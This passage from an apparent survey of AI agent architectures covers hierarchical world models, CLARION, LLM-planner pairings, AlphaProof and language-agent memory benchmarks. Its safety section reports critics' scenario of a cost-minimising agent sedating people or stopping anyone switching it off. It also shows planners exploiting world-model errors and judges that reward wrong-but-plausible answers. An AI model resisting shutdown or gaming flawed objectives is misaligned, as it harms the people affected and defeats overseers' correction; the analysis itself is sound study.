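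The hierarchy helps in AntMaze because the robot's legs swing many times faster than its body moves through the maze. The upper levels keep the robot's position but lose most of the information about its legs, which they cannot predict far ahead. In the level-1 representation, almost all distant places look equally far from the goal, so the planner gets little guidance. At the higher levels, the distance to the goal grows steadily along the corridors. Using one of these upper-level distances with a single-level planner raised success to at most 31.3%, so most of the three-level model's improvement also required subgoals.

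On Push-T, the two-level model matched or beat LeWorldModel, but the three-level model performed poorly however much computing the planner used. Zhang and colleagues think a shortage of data is the likely cause. Each training clip has to fit inside one recorded episode, and Push-T episodes average only 125 moments. The three-level model needs clips of 61 moments and the four-level model needs 121, so they had 58% and 14% as many clips as LeWorldModel. The team did not test this explanation by recording longer episodes.

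Training on video of real robots led to another kind of collapse. The background differed between recordings but stayed the same within each, so it was the easiest thing to predict. The encoder learned to represent the room and ignore the arm, which made the plans worthless. SIGReg did not prevent this because the representations still varied from room to room. The team fixed the problem by adding a training task, which was to predict the action taken between two consecutive representations. With this task, adding a second level improved the plans, but the team judged them only by how closely they followed recorded movements, and H-JEPA has not yet controlled a physical robot.

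### Learning to propose plans

*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) replaced H-JEPA's planner and left its world models unchanged. H-JEPA planned by gradient search, which took about 97% of the running time on the longer tasks, and an AntMaze episode could last more than 90 seconds. WARP-JEPA instead uses a small trained network at each level to propose several plans at once, 32 at the top and 16 below. The frozen world model predicts the result of each plan, and the agent takes the plan with the lowest cost.

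The new planner was 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on long tasks and usually more successful. Li and colleagues also trained their own copies of H-JEPA, which gave different results from the original:

| Task and number of levels | Original H-JEPA | Retrained H-JEPA | Retrained, with learned proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, 2 | 39.3% | 45.3% | 78.7% |
| AntMaze, 3 | 73.3% | 58.7% | 80.7% |
| AntMaze, 4 | 63.3% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
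| Push-T, 2 | – | 40.8% | 64.7% |
| Push-T, 3 | – | 15.2% | 17.9% |
| Push-T, 4 | – | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Adding a fourth level did not make the retrained models worse at AntMaze, so the original drop looks more like chance. With learned proposals, two levels did almost as well as three or four. Much of the benefit of more levels in AntMaze may therefore have come from making gradient search easier, and a better planner can provide most of that benefit without the extra levels.

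Planning still failed on Push-T because a new planner does not improve a poor world model. Li and colleagues attribute the four-level failure to the top level's 40-moment steps, which they say are too long to capture contact with the block. This differs from the original explanation, and no experiment has yet distinguished between the two.

These proposals partly carry out LeCun's idea of training a policy to reproduce planned behaviour. However, the networks learn from the world model's predicted costs and from recorded actions rather than by imitating finished plans, and the world model still makes the final choice. On Push-T, a single proposal at the top level succeeded 18.7% of the time, against 48.0% when the world model chose among 32. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of this selection, because training had encouraged the 32 proposals to specialise.

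The same test showed how a planner can exploit errors in its model. The world model predicted that plans found by gradient search would end much closer to the goal than an expert's recorded actions, with a median cost of 16.9 against 215. Yet those plans succeeded only 42.0% of the time. The learned proposals had a higher predicted cost, 73.7, but succeeded at least as often. Searching harder had mostly found actions that the model wrongly predicted would work.

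### What exists and what is missing

Perception, the world model and an actor that plans have all been implemented. An important gap is that the world models predict only one outcome for each action. Huang notes that earlier JEPA world models left out uncertainty about the future, and H-JEPA does too. LeCun considered representing several possible futures one of the hardest problems in the design.

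The short-term memory is rudimentary. H-JEPA's predictors receive at most the last few states, whereas LeCun described a store with an entry for each object and place. Moving a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room would update only the three entries for the bottle, the kitchen and the dining room.

None of these systems has an intrinsic cost or a critic. Their only cost is the distance to a goal image or subgoal. Huang mentions other work that shapes the representation so that distances approximate a value function, which would partly replace the critic.

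LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his design, and it remains so. H-JEPA performs one of the configurator's tasks, producing subgoals, but it does so at fixed intervals and a person chooses the goal. It has no component that selects the next task, adjusts the weights in the cost or prepares perception for a particular task.

The implementations also separate learning from decision-making more strictly than the proposal did. LeCun's agent could correct its world model and train its critic while working. V-JEPA 2-AC, H-JEPA and WARP-JEPA do all their learning beforehand, so finding a door locked would not change a robot's later predictions about that door.

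### Does a fixed cost make the agent controllable?

LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost must never change, because an agent that could alter it might drift towards bad behaviour. He also thinks it is easier to specify an objective than to program behaviour for every situation, and that an agent with an objective will adapt when something unexpected happens. Safety rules could be terms in the cost. An advantage of keeping the cost separate is that an engineer could add a penalty for moving fast near people, and the planner would take it into account without retraining, provided the world model represents people and speed.

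Critics in AI safety object that nobody knows how to write a cost that a very capable agent could safely minimise. LeCun suggests, for example, making a robot find human pain unpleasant. An agent that minimised the pain it perceived might sedate people or avoid looking at them. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could not reduce pain afterwards. The adaptability that LeCun counts as a strength makes this worse, because the agent would find unforeseen ways to lower the cost, and if the cost were immutable, the mistake in it could not be corrected.

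The intrinsic cost is also not entirely fixed, because it depends on modules that learn. Suppose one number in the robot's representation is high when a person is close, and the cost penalises that number. If further training changes what the number represents, the same formula will penalise something else. The configurator can change the weights of the intrinsic terms too, and LeCun warned that complicated adjustments could make the agent's basic drives, including its safety rules, hard to control.

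The Push-T result raises another problem, which would remain even if the cost were perfect. The planner minimises the cost of predicted states, so it can choose a harmful action if the world model wrongly predicts a harmless result. A more thorough search is more likely to find such an action. The objection is therefore currently stronger than LeCun's claim, although no one has tested either on an agent with a real intrinsic cost. Some safety researchers would avoid the problem by building a predictor without goals.

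## Neural networks paired with symbolic reasoning

A planner that relies on a learned model can choose actions that work only in the model, as the Push-T experiments showed. Some designers therefore pair a neural network with explicit rules, or with a program that checks the network's proposals. An early example is CLARION, which the cognitive scientist Ron Sun and colleagues have developed since the 1990s.

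### CLARION's two levels

CLARION stores two kinds of knowledge about the same actions. Its lower level is a neural network that estimates the value of each action by Q-learning, and its upper level holds if-then rules. The levels correspond to psychology's distinction between implicit skills, which people find hard to put into words, and explicit knowledge, which they can state.

In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998), the agent observes its situation at each step, gets a value for each action from a neural network and looks for matching rules. It combines the values with the rules to choose an action, acts, and uses the result to update both the network and the rules.

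One way of combining them is a weighted sum. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, give the network four times the weight of the rules:

*v*(*a*) = 0.2 × *l*(*a*) + 0.8 × *q*(*a*)

Here *l* is 1 if a rule recommends action *a* and 0 if none does, and *q* is the network's estimate. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* to the power *v*/0.01. If the parcel robot's network rates the lift at 0.5 and the ramp at 0.7, but a rule recommends the lift, then *v* is 0.60 for the lift and 0.56 for the ramp, and the robot takes the lift about 98% of the time. The ramp would become the more likely choice if the network rated it more than 0.25 above the lift.

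Wilson, Helie and Sun describe other arrangements in *The Action-Centered Subsystem*. The agent can choose one level at random, with better odds for the level that has succeeded more often, or let a rule block an action that the network would select.

### Turning habits into rules and rules into habits

CLARION can create a rule from a single successful action. It does so when no existing rule covers the action and

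*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > threshold

The left side is the error that trains the network, so a new rule appears when an action turns out clearly better than the network expected. At first the rule applies only to the exact situation in which the action succeeded. CLARION then counts how often the rule leads to good and bad results, and does the same for slightly broader and narrower versions of it. It compares two versions, *A* and *B*, by their success rates:

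gain(*A*, *B*) = log₂ [ (good*A* + 1) / (good*A* + bad*A* + 2) ] − log₂ [ (good*B* + 1) / (good*B* + bad*B* + 2) ]

For example, suppose the robot has a quick lift ride one morning when the lift is already on the ground floor. It stores the rule "If it is morning and the lift is on the ground floor, take the lift." After five good rides and one bad one, the rule's adjusted success rate is 6/8, or 0.75. Taking the lift in all situations has had nine good and nine bad results, a rate of 0.5. The gain is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, so the rule looks useful. A version that also covers lunchtime has eight good results and one bad, a rate of 0.82, so CLARION adopts it. CLARION narrows a rule that does badly, and deletes it if no situation is left for it to match.

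Unlike Soar's chunks, which come from a chain of reasoning, a CLARION rule may come from a chance success. The counts are meant to help identify such rules, but the robot may act on a bad rule several times first.

Knowledge can also pass from the rules to the network. If someone tells the robot to avoid the lift at lunchtime, the instruction becomes a rule that the robot can follow immediately. From the resulting journeys, the network gradually learns to prefer the ramp at lunchtime by itself. Sun, Helie and Wilson call this top-down learning in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*.

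CLARION divides its two levels by the form of their knowledge, and both levels learn and contribute to decisions.

### The sugar factory

Slusarz and Sun used CLARION to model an experiment that Stanley and colleagues published in 1989. People ran a simulated sugar factory for 200 trials. On each trial they chose one of 12 workforce levels, *W*, and tried to keep production, *P*, at a target level. The simulation calculated production from the workforce and the previous level of production, *P*₁:

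*P* = 2*W* − *P*₁ + noise

The noise could move production up or down by one level, and a result within one level of the target counted as a success.

One group learned to choose the workforce level halfway between current production and the target. If production is 4 and the target is 6, this rule gives a workforce of 5, which brings production to 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. Another group studied 12 correct examples. A third received no instruction but explained their thinking after every ten trials, and a control group received no instruction and gave no explanations.

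| Group | People's successes per 10 trials | CLARION's successes per 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.97 | 2.28 |
| Explained their thinking | 2.57 | 2.95 |
| Given the rule | 4.00 | 4.07 |
| Studied examples | 4.63 | 4.09 |

For the two instructed groups, Slusarz and Sun put the rule or the examples into CLARION's upper level. For the group that explained its thinking, they made CLARION quicker to discard weak rules and try new ones. In this task, CLARION tested simple formulas as possible rules instead of extracting rules from successful actions.

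CLARION reproduced the benefit of both explanation and instruction. Like people, it also used the rule inconsistently, since always following it would bring success about eight times in ten. But Slusarz and Sun chose different settings to represent each group. The match therefore shows that a two-level system can behave like people in this task, but it is weaker evidence that human skill has two levels.

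Relying more on rules does not always help. Sun, Merrill and Peterson tested people on steering a simulated submarine through a minefield. Those who explained their thinking on 15 of 25 attempts succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 33% for those who explained it less often. CLARION's performance also fell when its developers made it create rules too readily.

Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, proposes using language models for the implicit level. Sun argues that training on large amounts of text gives them something like human intuition, and that explicit rules would add more reliable reasoning. The argument relies on 2023 tests of GPT-4, which predate models trained to reason at length, so it may underestimate what a language model can do without rules. Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive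 Architecture*, have begun testing the idea with SBERT, a small language model. Their system extracts rules made of short word sequences to predict people's personalities from essays. They describe the experiments as ongoing and give no accuracy figures.

### OpenCog Hyperon's shared store

CLARION keeps its network and rules separate, while OpenCog Hyperon stores many kinds of knowledge in one large network of nodes and links called the Atomspace. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), several reasoning and learning processes read and update the Atomspace and help each other as needed. For example, one process might add a fact that another uses in a logical deduction.

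The processes are also stored in the Atomspace. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains that programs in its language, MeTTa, are part of the same network and can rewrite other parts of it, including other programs. Hyperon can therefore, in principle, change its methods of reasoning as well as its facts, which Soar and ACT-R cannot do. Language models connect to Hyperon through a "neural space", which MeTTa programs can query the same way they query the Atomspace.

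A shared store lets any process use what another has learned without a special interface between them, but it also lets one process's mistake reach all the others. Few measurements so far show how well this works, or whether an agent built with Hyperon performs better than one made of separate parts.

### Two ways to pair a language model with a planner

A classical planner, such as Shakey's STRIPS, needs a formal description of the problem, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Language models can work from ordinary English, but the models of 2023 were poor at planning. Researchers proposed two ways to combine the strengths of planners and language models.

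Suppose a truck is in Paris and a parcel is in Lyon. Roads connect Paris with Lyon and Paris with London, and the parcel has to go to London. In LLM+P, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, the language model only translates:

1. A person supplies the rules for each action. For example, the truck can drive between two cities only if a road connects them.
2. The language model turns the request into formal statements, such as "at(truck, Paris)" and "at(parcel, Lyon)", with "at(parcel, London)" as the goal.
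3. The planner finds a solution: drive to Lyon, load the parcel, drive to Paris, drive to London, unload.

In LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, the language model suggests the plan and other programs check it:

1. The model suggests driving to Lyon, loading the parcel, driving to London and unloading.
2. A checker simulates the plan and reports that the third action is impossible because no road connects Lyon with London.
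3. The model receives this report and adds a stop in Paris.
4. The checker accepts the new plan.

In LLM+P, the planner makes the decision, so a mistake is most likely in the language model's translation of the task. If the task is to deliver a parcel from Lyon to London and the model writes the goal as "at(truck, London)", the planner will send the truck to London and leave the parcel in Lyon. In LLM-Modulo, the model chooses the plan and the checker can only reject it. If the formal description is right, the checker will reject any bad plan, but the model may never generate a good one.

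Early results showed large benefits. In the original LLM+P tests, GPT-4 solved about 20% of block-stacking problems by itself and about 90% with the planner, although neither method solved any floor-tile painting problems. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that, with up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of blocks problems and 70% of delivery problems. When the names in the blocks problems were disguised, it solved only about 10%, even with feedback.

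Later systems divided the work differently. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes one that breaks a large problem into smaller ones, using the language model DeepSeek-R1 and a classical planner. It solved more than 95% of problems in three domains, though breaking up the problems sometimes led to worse plans.

### Do language models still need the planner?

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models without outside tools. They created 45 new problems in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Some blocks problems had up to 477 blocks, whereas a popular earlier test had at most five. An independent program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

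Corrêa and colleagues also made a version of each problem with random strings in place of all the names. The truck problem might then contain a statement like "xq7(b2, k9)", with nothing to indicate that *b2* is a truck. Classical planners ignore the meaning of names, so their scores stay the same.

| System | Standard names, out of 360 | Disguised names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
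| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Language models no longer need a planner to solve hard problems of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat two competition-winning planners on problems with standard names, and it nearly matched the better of them when the names were disguised.

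Its reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, so memories of similar problems may have helped. But it never recognised the other four, and its total on those fell only from 141 to 134, so familiarity with the domain cannot explain most of its success.

The names used in a problem still affect how well models perform, especially when someone chooses them to make the model fail. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that the performance of two other reasoning models, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b, dropped steeply on problems with names chosen this way. The drop was sometimes easy to reverse. In one test, asking o4-mini to translate the names back into meaningful ones raised its success rate from 60% to 98%.

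There are still reasons to use a planner. The classical planners ran on one processor core and usually solved a problem in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips and far more energy. Planners also remain much better at finding the shortest possible plan, a task Corrêa and colleagues did not test. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so the experiment depended on an outside checker.

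The two approaches also have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 problems about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using whichever of the two did better in each domain would have solved 279 problems. Choosing this way requires knowing the results in advance, but the total suggests that a combination could still beat either one alone.

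A language model can also write a planner. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) describes models that wrote programs to solve any problem in a given domain. The model reasons about a domain once, and an ordinary program then makes all the decisions. The programs solved 563 test problems, while the planner LAMA solved 557. Removing meaningful names from the PDDL descriptions often didn't hurt performance, and in several cases the resulting programs performed better.

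### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

In mathematics, a checker can guarantee that a neural network's answer is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A user states a theorem and gives instructions called tactics, each of which solves part of the problem or turns it into a simpler one. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules.

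For example, suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself.

1. The first tactic unpacks the assumptions, which gives *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*. The goal is now to find a number *c* for which *m* + *n* = *c* + *c*.
2. The network suggests *c* = *a* × *b*. The remaining goal is *a* + *a* + *b* + *b* = *ab* + *ab*, which is false in general, so no tactic can finish the proof.
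3. The search goes back and tries *c* = *a* + *b*. A tactic for basic arithmetic proves the remaining equation, and Lean accepts the proof.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to choose proof tactics. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's training method, with proof steps in place of game moves. The state is the current goal and the facts already proved. A correct proof earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

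*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof gets its practice problems. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal statements. The training loop then has four steps:

1. The network suggests tactics for a statement, and a search explores the most promising ones.
2. Lean carries out each tactic and returns the goals that remain, or rejects the tactic.
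3. If the search completes a proof, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to suggest similar steps.
4. The improved network tries the statements again and can prove some that were too hard before.

AlphaProof can practice on problems that come without proofs. Even a mistranslated problem can be useful, because it is usually still a meaningful statement that AlphaProof can try to prove.

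AlphaProof can also keep learning while it works on a single problem. For a very hard theorem, it creates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and runs the training loop on those alone. Unlike AlphaZero, it can therefore change its weights before it gives its answer.

AlphaProof solved three problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) described as the first AI performance at the level of a silver medallist. AlphaProof's developers still saw limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

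Its successors have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. AxiomProver and another system, Aristotle, have also written Lean proofs that solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

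Mathematicians now also use such systems to check existing research. One, called Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It worked from a detailed human-written plan for the 8-dimensional proof and from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

### What a mechanical check makes possible

A proof checker such as Lean makes an unreliable network useful by identifying which of its proofs are correct. If each attempt at a theorem independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the network has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one proof in 5,000 attempts. The same check provides a reliable reward for training, so the network's success rate can rise without human grading.

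Outside mathematics, the judge is often a person or another neural network, and its mistakes matter much more. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 answers are right, and a judge accepts all 10 but also accepts only 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 110 answers, about 100 of them wrong. Training on the judge's decisions would then mostly reward the network for wrong answers that look right.

Even a perfect checker only compares an answer with a formal statement. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to make sure that the theorem states what the mathematician intended. A plan checker's description also has to match the physical world. If it lists the lift as working when it is out of order, the checker will approve the parcel robot's route and the robot will get stuck.

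Software tests catch some errors, but a program that passes every test may still be wrong, as with the world model that lacked a rule for a situation its tests never included. Many everyday tasks, such as advising a patient or deciding which parcel is most urgent, have no agreed formal definition of a correct answer. An architecture can still use separate components to propose and check answers to these tasks, but the checker has to rely on learned or human judgement, which can be mistaken.

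## Language agents: a fixed model inside a decision loop

Coding agents have a checker too, because they can run a program's tests and revise their work when one fails. A language model proposes each step, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. By 2023 researchers had built many language agents around such a loop, but each project described its parts in its own terms. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a shared vocabulary called CoALA, based on Soar and other older architectures.

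### CoALA's memories and decision cycle

The earliest production rules rewrote one string of symbols as another. A language model also turns one text into another, but it assigns a probability to every possible continuation instead of following handwritten rules. Sumers and colleagues suggest that the control structures researchers built for production systems can also turn a language model into an agent.

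A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so CoALA adds four kinds of memory:

- Working memory holds what the agent needs for the current decision, such as its goal and latest observations. The harness builds the model's input from it.
- Episodic and semantic memory hold past experiences and facts, as they do in Soar.
- Procedural memory holds skills. It includes both the model's weights and the agent's program code.

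External actions affect or observe the world outside the agent. Internal actions read or change its memories. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning adds conclusions to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. Few agents in 2023 did all of this. ReAct, one of the simplest, reasons once, then proposes a single action and executes it. SayCan, a kitchen robot, scores each of 551 fixed skills and has no internal actions. Tree of Thoughts proposes several lines of reasoning, evaluates them and can go back to an earlier one.

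CoALA treats learning as one of the actions an agent can choose. Dyna, by contrast, learns at every step, and Soar forms chunks automatically when it resolves an impasse.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose the parcel robot's software has a function that returns the average lift journey time. A test expects 6.4 minutes, but the function returns 384. A programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix it.

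1. The harness gives the model the request, the test's output and a file of notes about the project. The notes come from semantic memory, and they are now in working memory with the rest.
2. The model proposes searching for the function. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and returns the code. This is an external action.
3. The model works out that 384 seconds is 6.4 minutes, so the function uses the wrong unit. It could change the test or the function. Most of the program expects minutes, so it selects the function.
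4. The harness makes the edit and runs all the tests. Another one now fails, because a display page had been dividing the result by 60. The cycle starts again and the model removes the division.
5. Every test passes. The model adds a line to the notes: "The lift log is in seconds. Convert to minutes when reading it." This is a learning action.

A saved transcript of the job could serve as episodic memory, and a reusable script for checking units would be procedural memory.

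The programmer's code is harder to classify because it is also stored text that the agent reads and writes. Sumers and colleagues suggest classifying such text by who controls it. Notes that only the agent can change are part of its memory. Code that other people may edit is part of the environment, so the agent should read it again before relying on it, much as Brooks's robots looked at a door again.

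A single piece of software can carry out several of CoALA's stages. In step 3, the model can propose, evaluate and select within one stretch of reasoning, and the harness then receives only the final command. CoALA covers only part of what an agent needs in a workplace. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) objects that the framework does not specify how agents should collaborate or how people should oversee them.

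### Learning with fixed weights

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes an agent's learning as

( *θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁ ) = *U*( *θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ )

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is everything the harness stores, *e* is new experience and *U* is the procedure that updates *θ* and *s*. In most language agents the weights stay fixed during use, so an update gives (*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁). Such an agent can learn during a job only by changing *s*, for example by saving notes, worked examples or code.

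Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, learns by saving code:

1. The language model sets a goal, such as making a stone sword.
2. It writes a short program to reach that goal, and the harness runs the program in the game.
3. The model reads the result. If the program failed, the model revises it and tries again.
4. If it worked, Voyager adds the program to a library of skills.
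5. For later goals, Voyager searches the library for relevant skills. New programs can call old ones, so the program for fighting a zombie can first make a sword.

According to Sumers and colleagues, Voyager explored more of the game than agents such as ReAct and progressed further through the game's tools. It also did better than versions without the library, which is good evidence that the saved skills helped. Sumers and colleagues warn that saving code is riskier than saving facts, because new code can introduce bugs or let the agent get around its designers' intentions.

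*CLIN* (2023) describes an agent that learns by saving text. The agent practised in ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant. When it repeated a task in the same surroundings, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that writes notes on its failures. Its memory also raised its score on the first attempt by 4 points in new surroundings and by 13 points on new tasks. Further practice added another 17 points in new surroundings and 7 points on new tasks.

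Saved text affects decisions less directly than a Soar chunk does. A chunk fires whenever its conditions match, but a note has its intended effect only if the harness retrieves it and the model interprets and follows it correctly. In the bug-fix example, a model that reads "Convert to minutes when reading it" might still convert the log after someone has changed it to record minutes.

Some designs do change parameters during use. *UniMem* (2026) proposes an agent that keeps new or rare tasks in a searchable store and gradually moves recurring patterns into extra blocks of parameters. The agent can then carry out familiar tasks without searching the store.

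### Whether memory helps with later tasks

Voyager and CLIN showed that stored experience can help. But remembered advice can also be wrong for the next task, and a test whose tasks have little in common may show neither benefit nor harm.

To address this, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built two kinds of task sequence in *AGENTCL* (2026). In the controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write a program for reading dates and later need it to import a calendar. The naive sequences do not guarantee that later tasks can reuse earlier work. The tasks covered coding, research, and language understanding and reasoning.

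The controlled sequences showed clearer differences between memory designs, mainly in how well each took in new knowledge. On naive sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. Shu and colleagues also built MemProbe, a memory that filters out unreliable experiences before storage, but they conclude that agents still need better designs. *AdMem* (2026) likewise finds that long-term memory helps when similar tasks recur and that the benefit varies between domains.

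*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined one way that memory causes harm. An agent repaired code over 12 rounds in which several families of task kept returning. It saved instructions that had passed tests, but an instruction learned from one family could hurt its work on another. When Cheng and colleagues kept the same record of learning and changed only retrieval, so that each task used its own family's instructions, the average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

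In a later run of 27 pairs of task sequences in random order, separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating, although every instruction in it had passed a test. Keeping separate memories requires knowing which family a task belongs to, which may be difficult outside a benchmark.

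Automatically improving the agent itself can do similar damage. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, to test programs that repeatedly improve an agent. Improvements built on one another only when the process also checked that new changes did not break what already worked.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on longer professional jobs. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, the agent compares versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, reviews security and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier findings along the way. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

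These figures are low partly because an agent that fails one level also forfeits the remaining ones. An agent with a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of levels and complete 24% of tasks. The pass rate reflects general ability as well as learning, since a more capable model could pass more levels without remembering anything. Letting agents revise failed work after feedback raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

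### Changing the harness or the model

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated learning from ability by running each agent twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The benchmark also reports a reward score, which uses the same formula but compares every agent with GPT-5.4 starting afresh.

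The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Some harnesses differ only in how they handle memory. "Full history" keeps the whole conversation in the model's context. "Notepad" has the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex summarise the conversation as it grows.

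| Model | Harness | Gain | Reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
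| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5% | 10.2% | $49.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4% | 8.0% | $7.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13.30 |

With the model fixed at GPT-5.4, the gain ranged from 7.8% to 20.2% across harnesses. ACE cost more than three times as much as full history and brought less than half the gain. With full history as the fixed harness, the gain ranged from 6.2% to 25.4% across models, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of harness. Several of the differences are within the margin of error, which was 9.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4 with full history.

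A simple record of everything did better than most of the systems for managing memory. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, where prices are in cents for one type of product and in dollars for others. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change. Agents often held on to early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Managed memory can make this worse when a summary preserves a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

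The harnesses also differed in what kind of learning they supported. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying knowledge over when conditions changed, but it adapted to the new conditions more slowly than the full-history and Claude Code setups. GPT-5.4 with full history kept almost no benefit when conditions changed, so its gain came mostly from repeated practice under the same conditions.

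These results favour full history partly because each sequence has only tens of problems. A coding agent that works on one project for a year will produce far more text than a model can read at once, and its harness will have to discard or summarise some of it. AAIF's *Agent memory* points out that choosing what to carry into the next call to the model is separate from choosing what to keep after the session ends.

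Better control over how an agent uses its memory can reduce the number of tokens (units of text) its model processes. In *From Memory to Guide*, Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested Composer, a program that manages how and when a coding agent applies stored skills instead of pasting them into the prompt. On 13 long software tasks, Composer raised the pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on the most complex ones and cut the main agent's token use by 32.2%. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and the reduction does not count any tokens that Composer itself used.

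It is unclear whether the benefits of a harness shrink as models improve. Results from Continual Learning Bench weakly suggest that they may. The notepad lowered the gain for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had made the least use of full history. Written notes may help most when a model is poor at learning from a long record, but the difference for Gemini is within the margin of error. The five models also came out within about five months of one another, so comparing them gives little evidence about progress over several generations.

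More capable models did not reliably learn more, either. With full history, Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. *SCLATE* (2026) also reports that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory, and recommends testing model, harness and memory together. A company that upgrades its agent's model may therefore need to retest its memory system.

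### Inherited or reinvented?

Many of these harnesses resemble older architectures, but CoALA's use of Soar is unusual. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and CLARION, with eight families of agent software and 42 systems built around particular mechanisms. They gave each match two codes.

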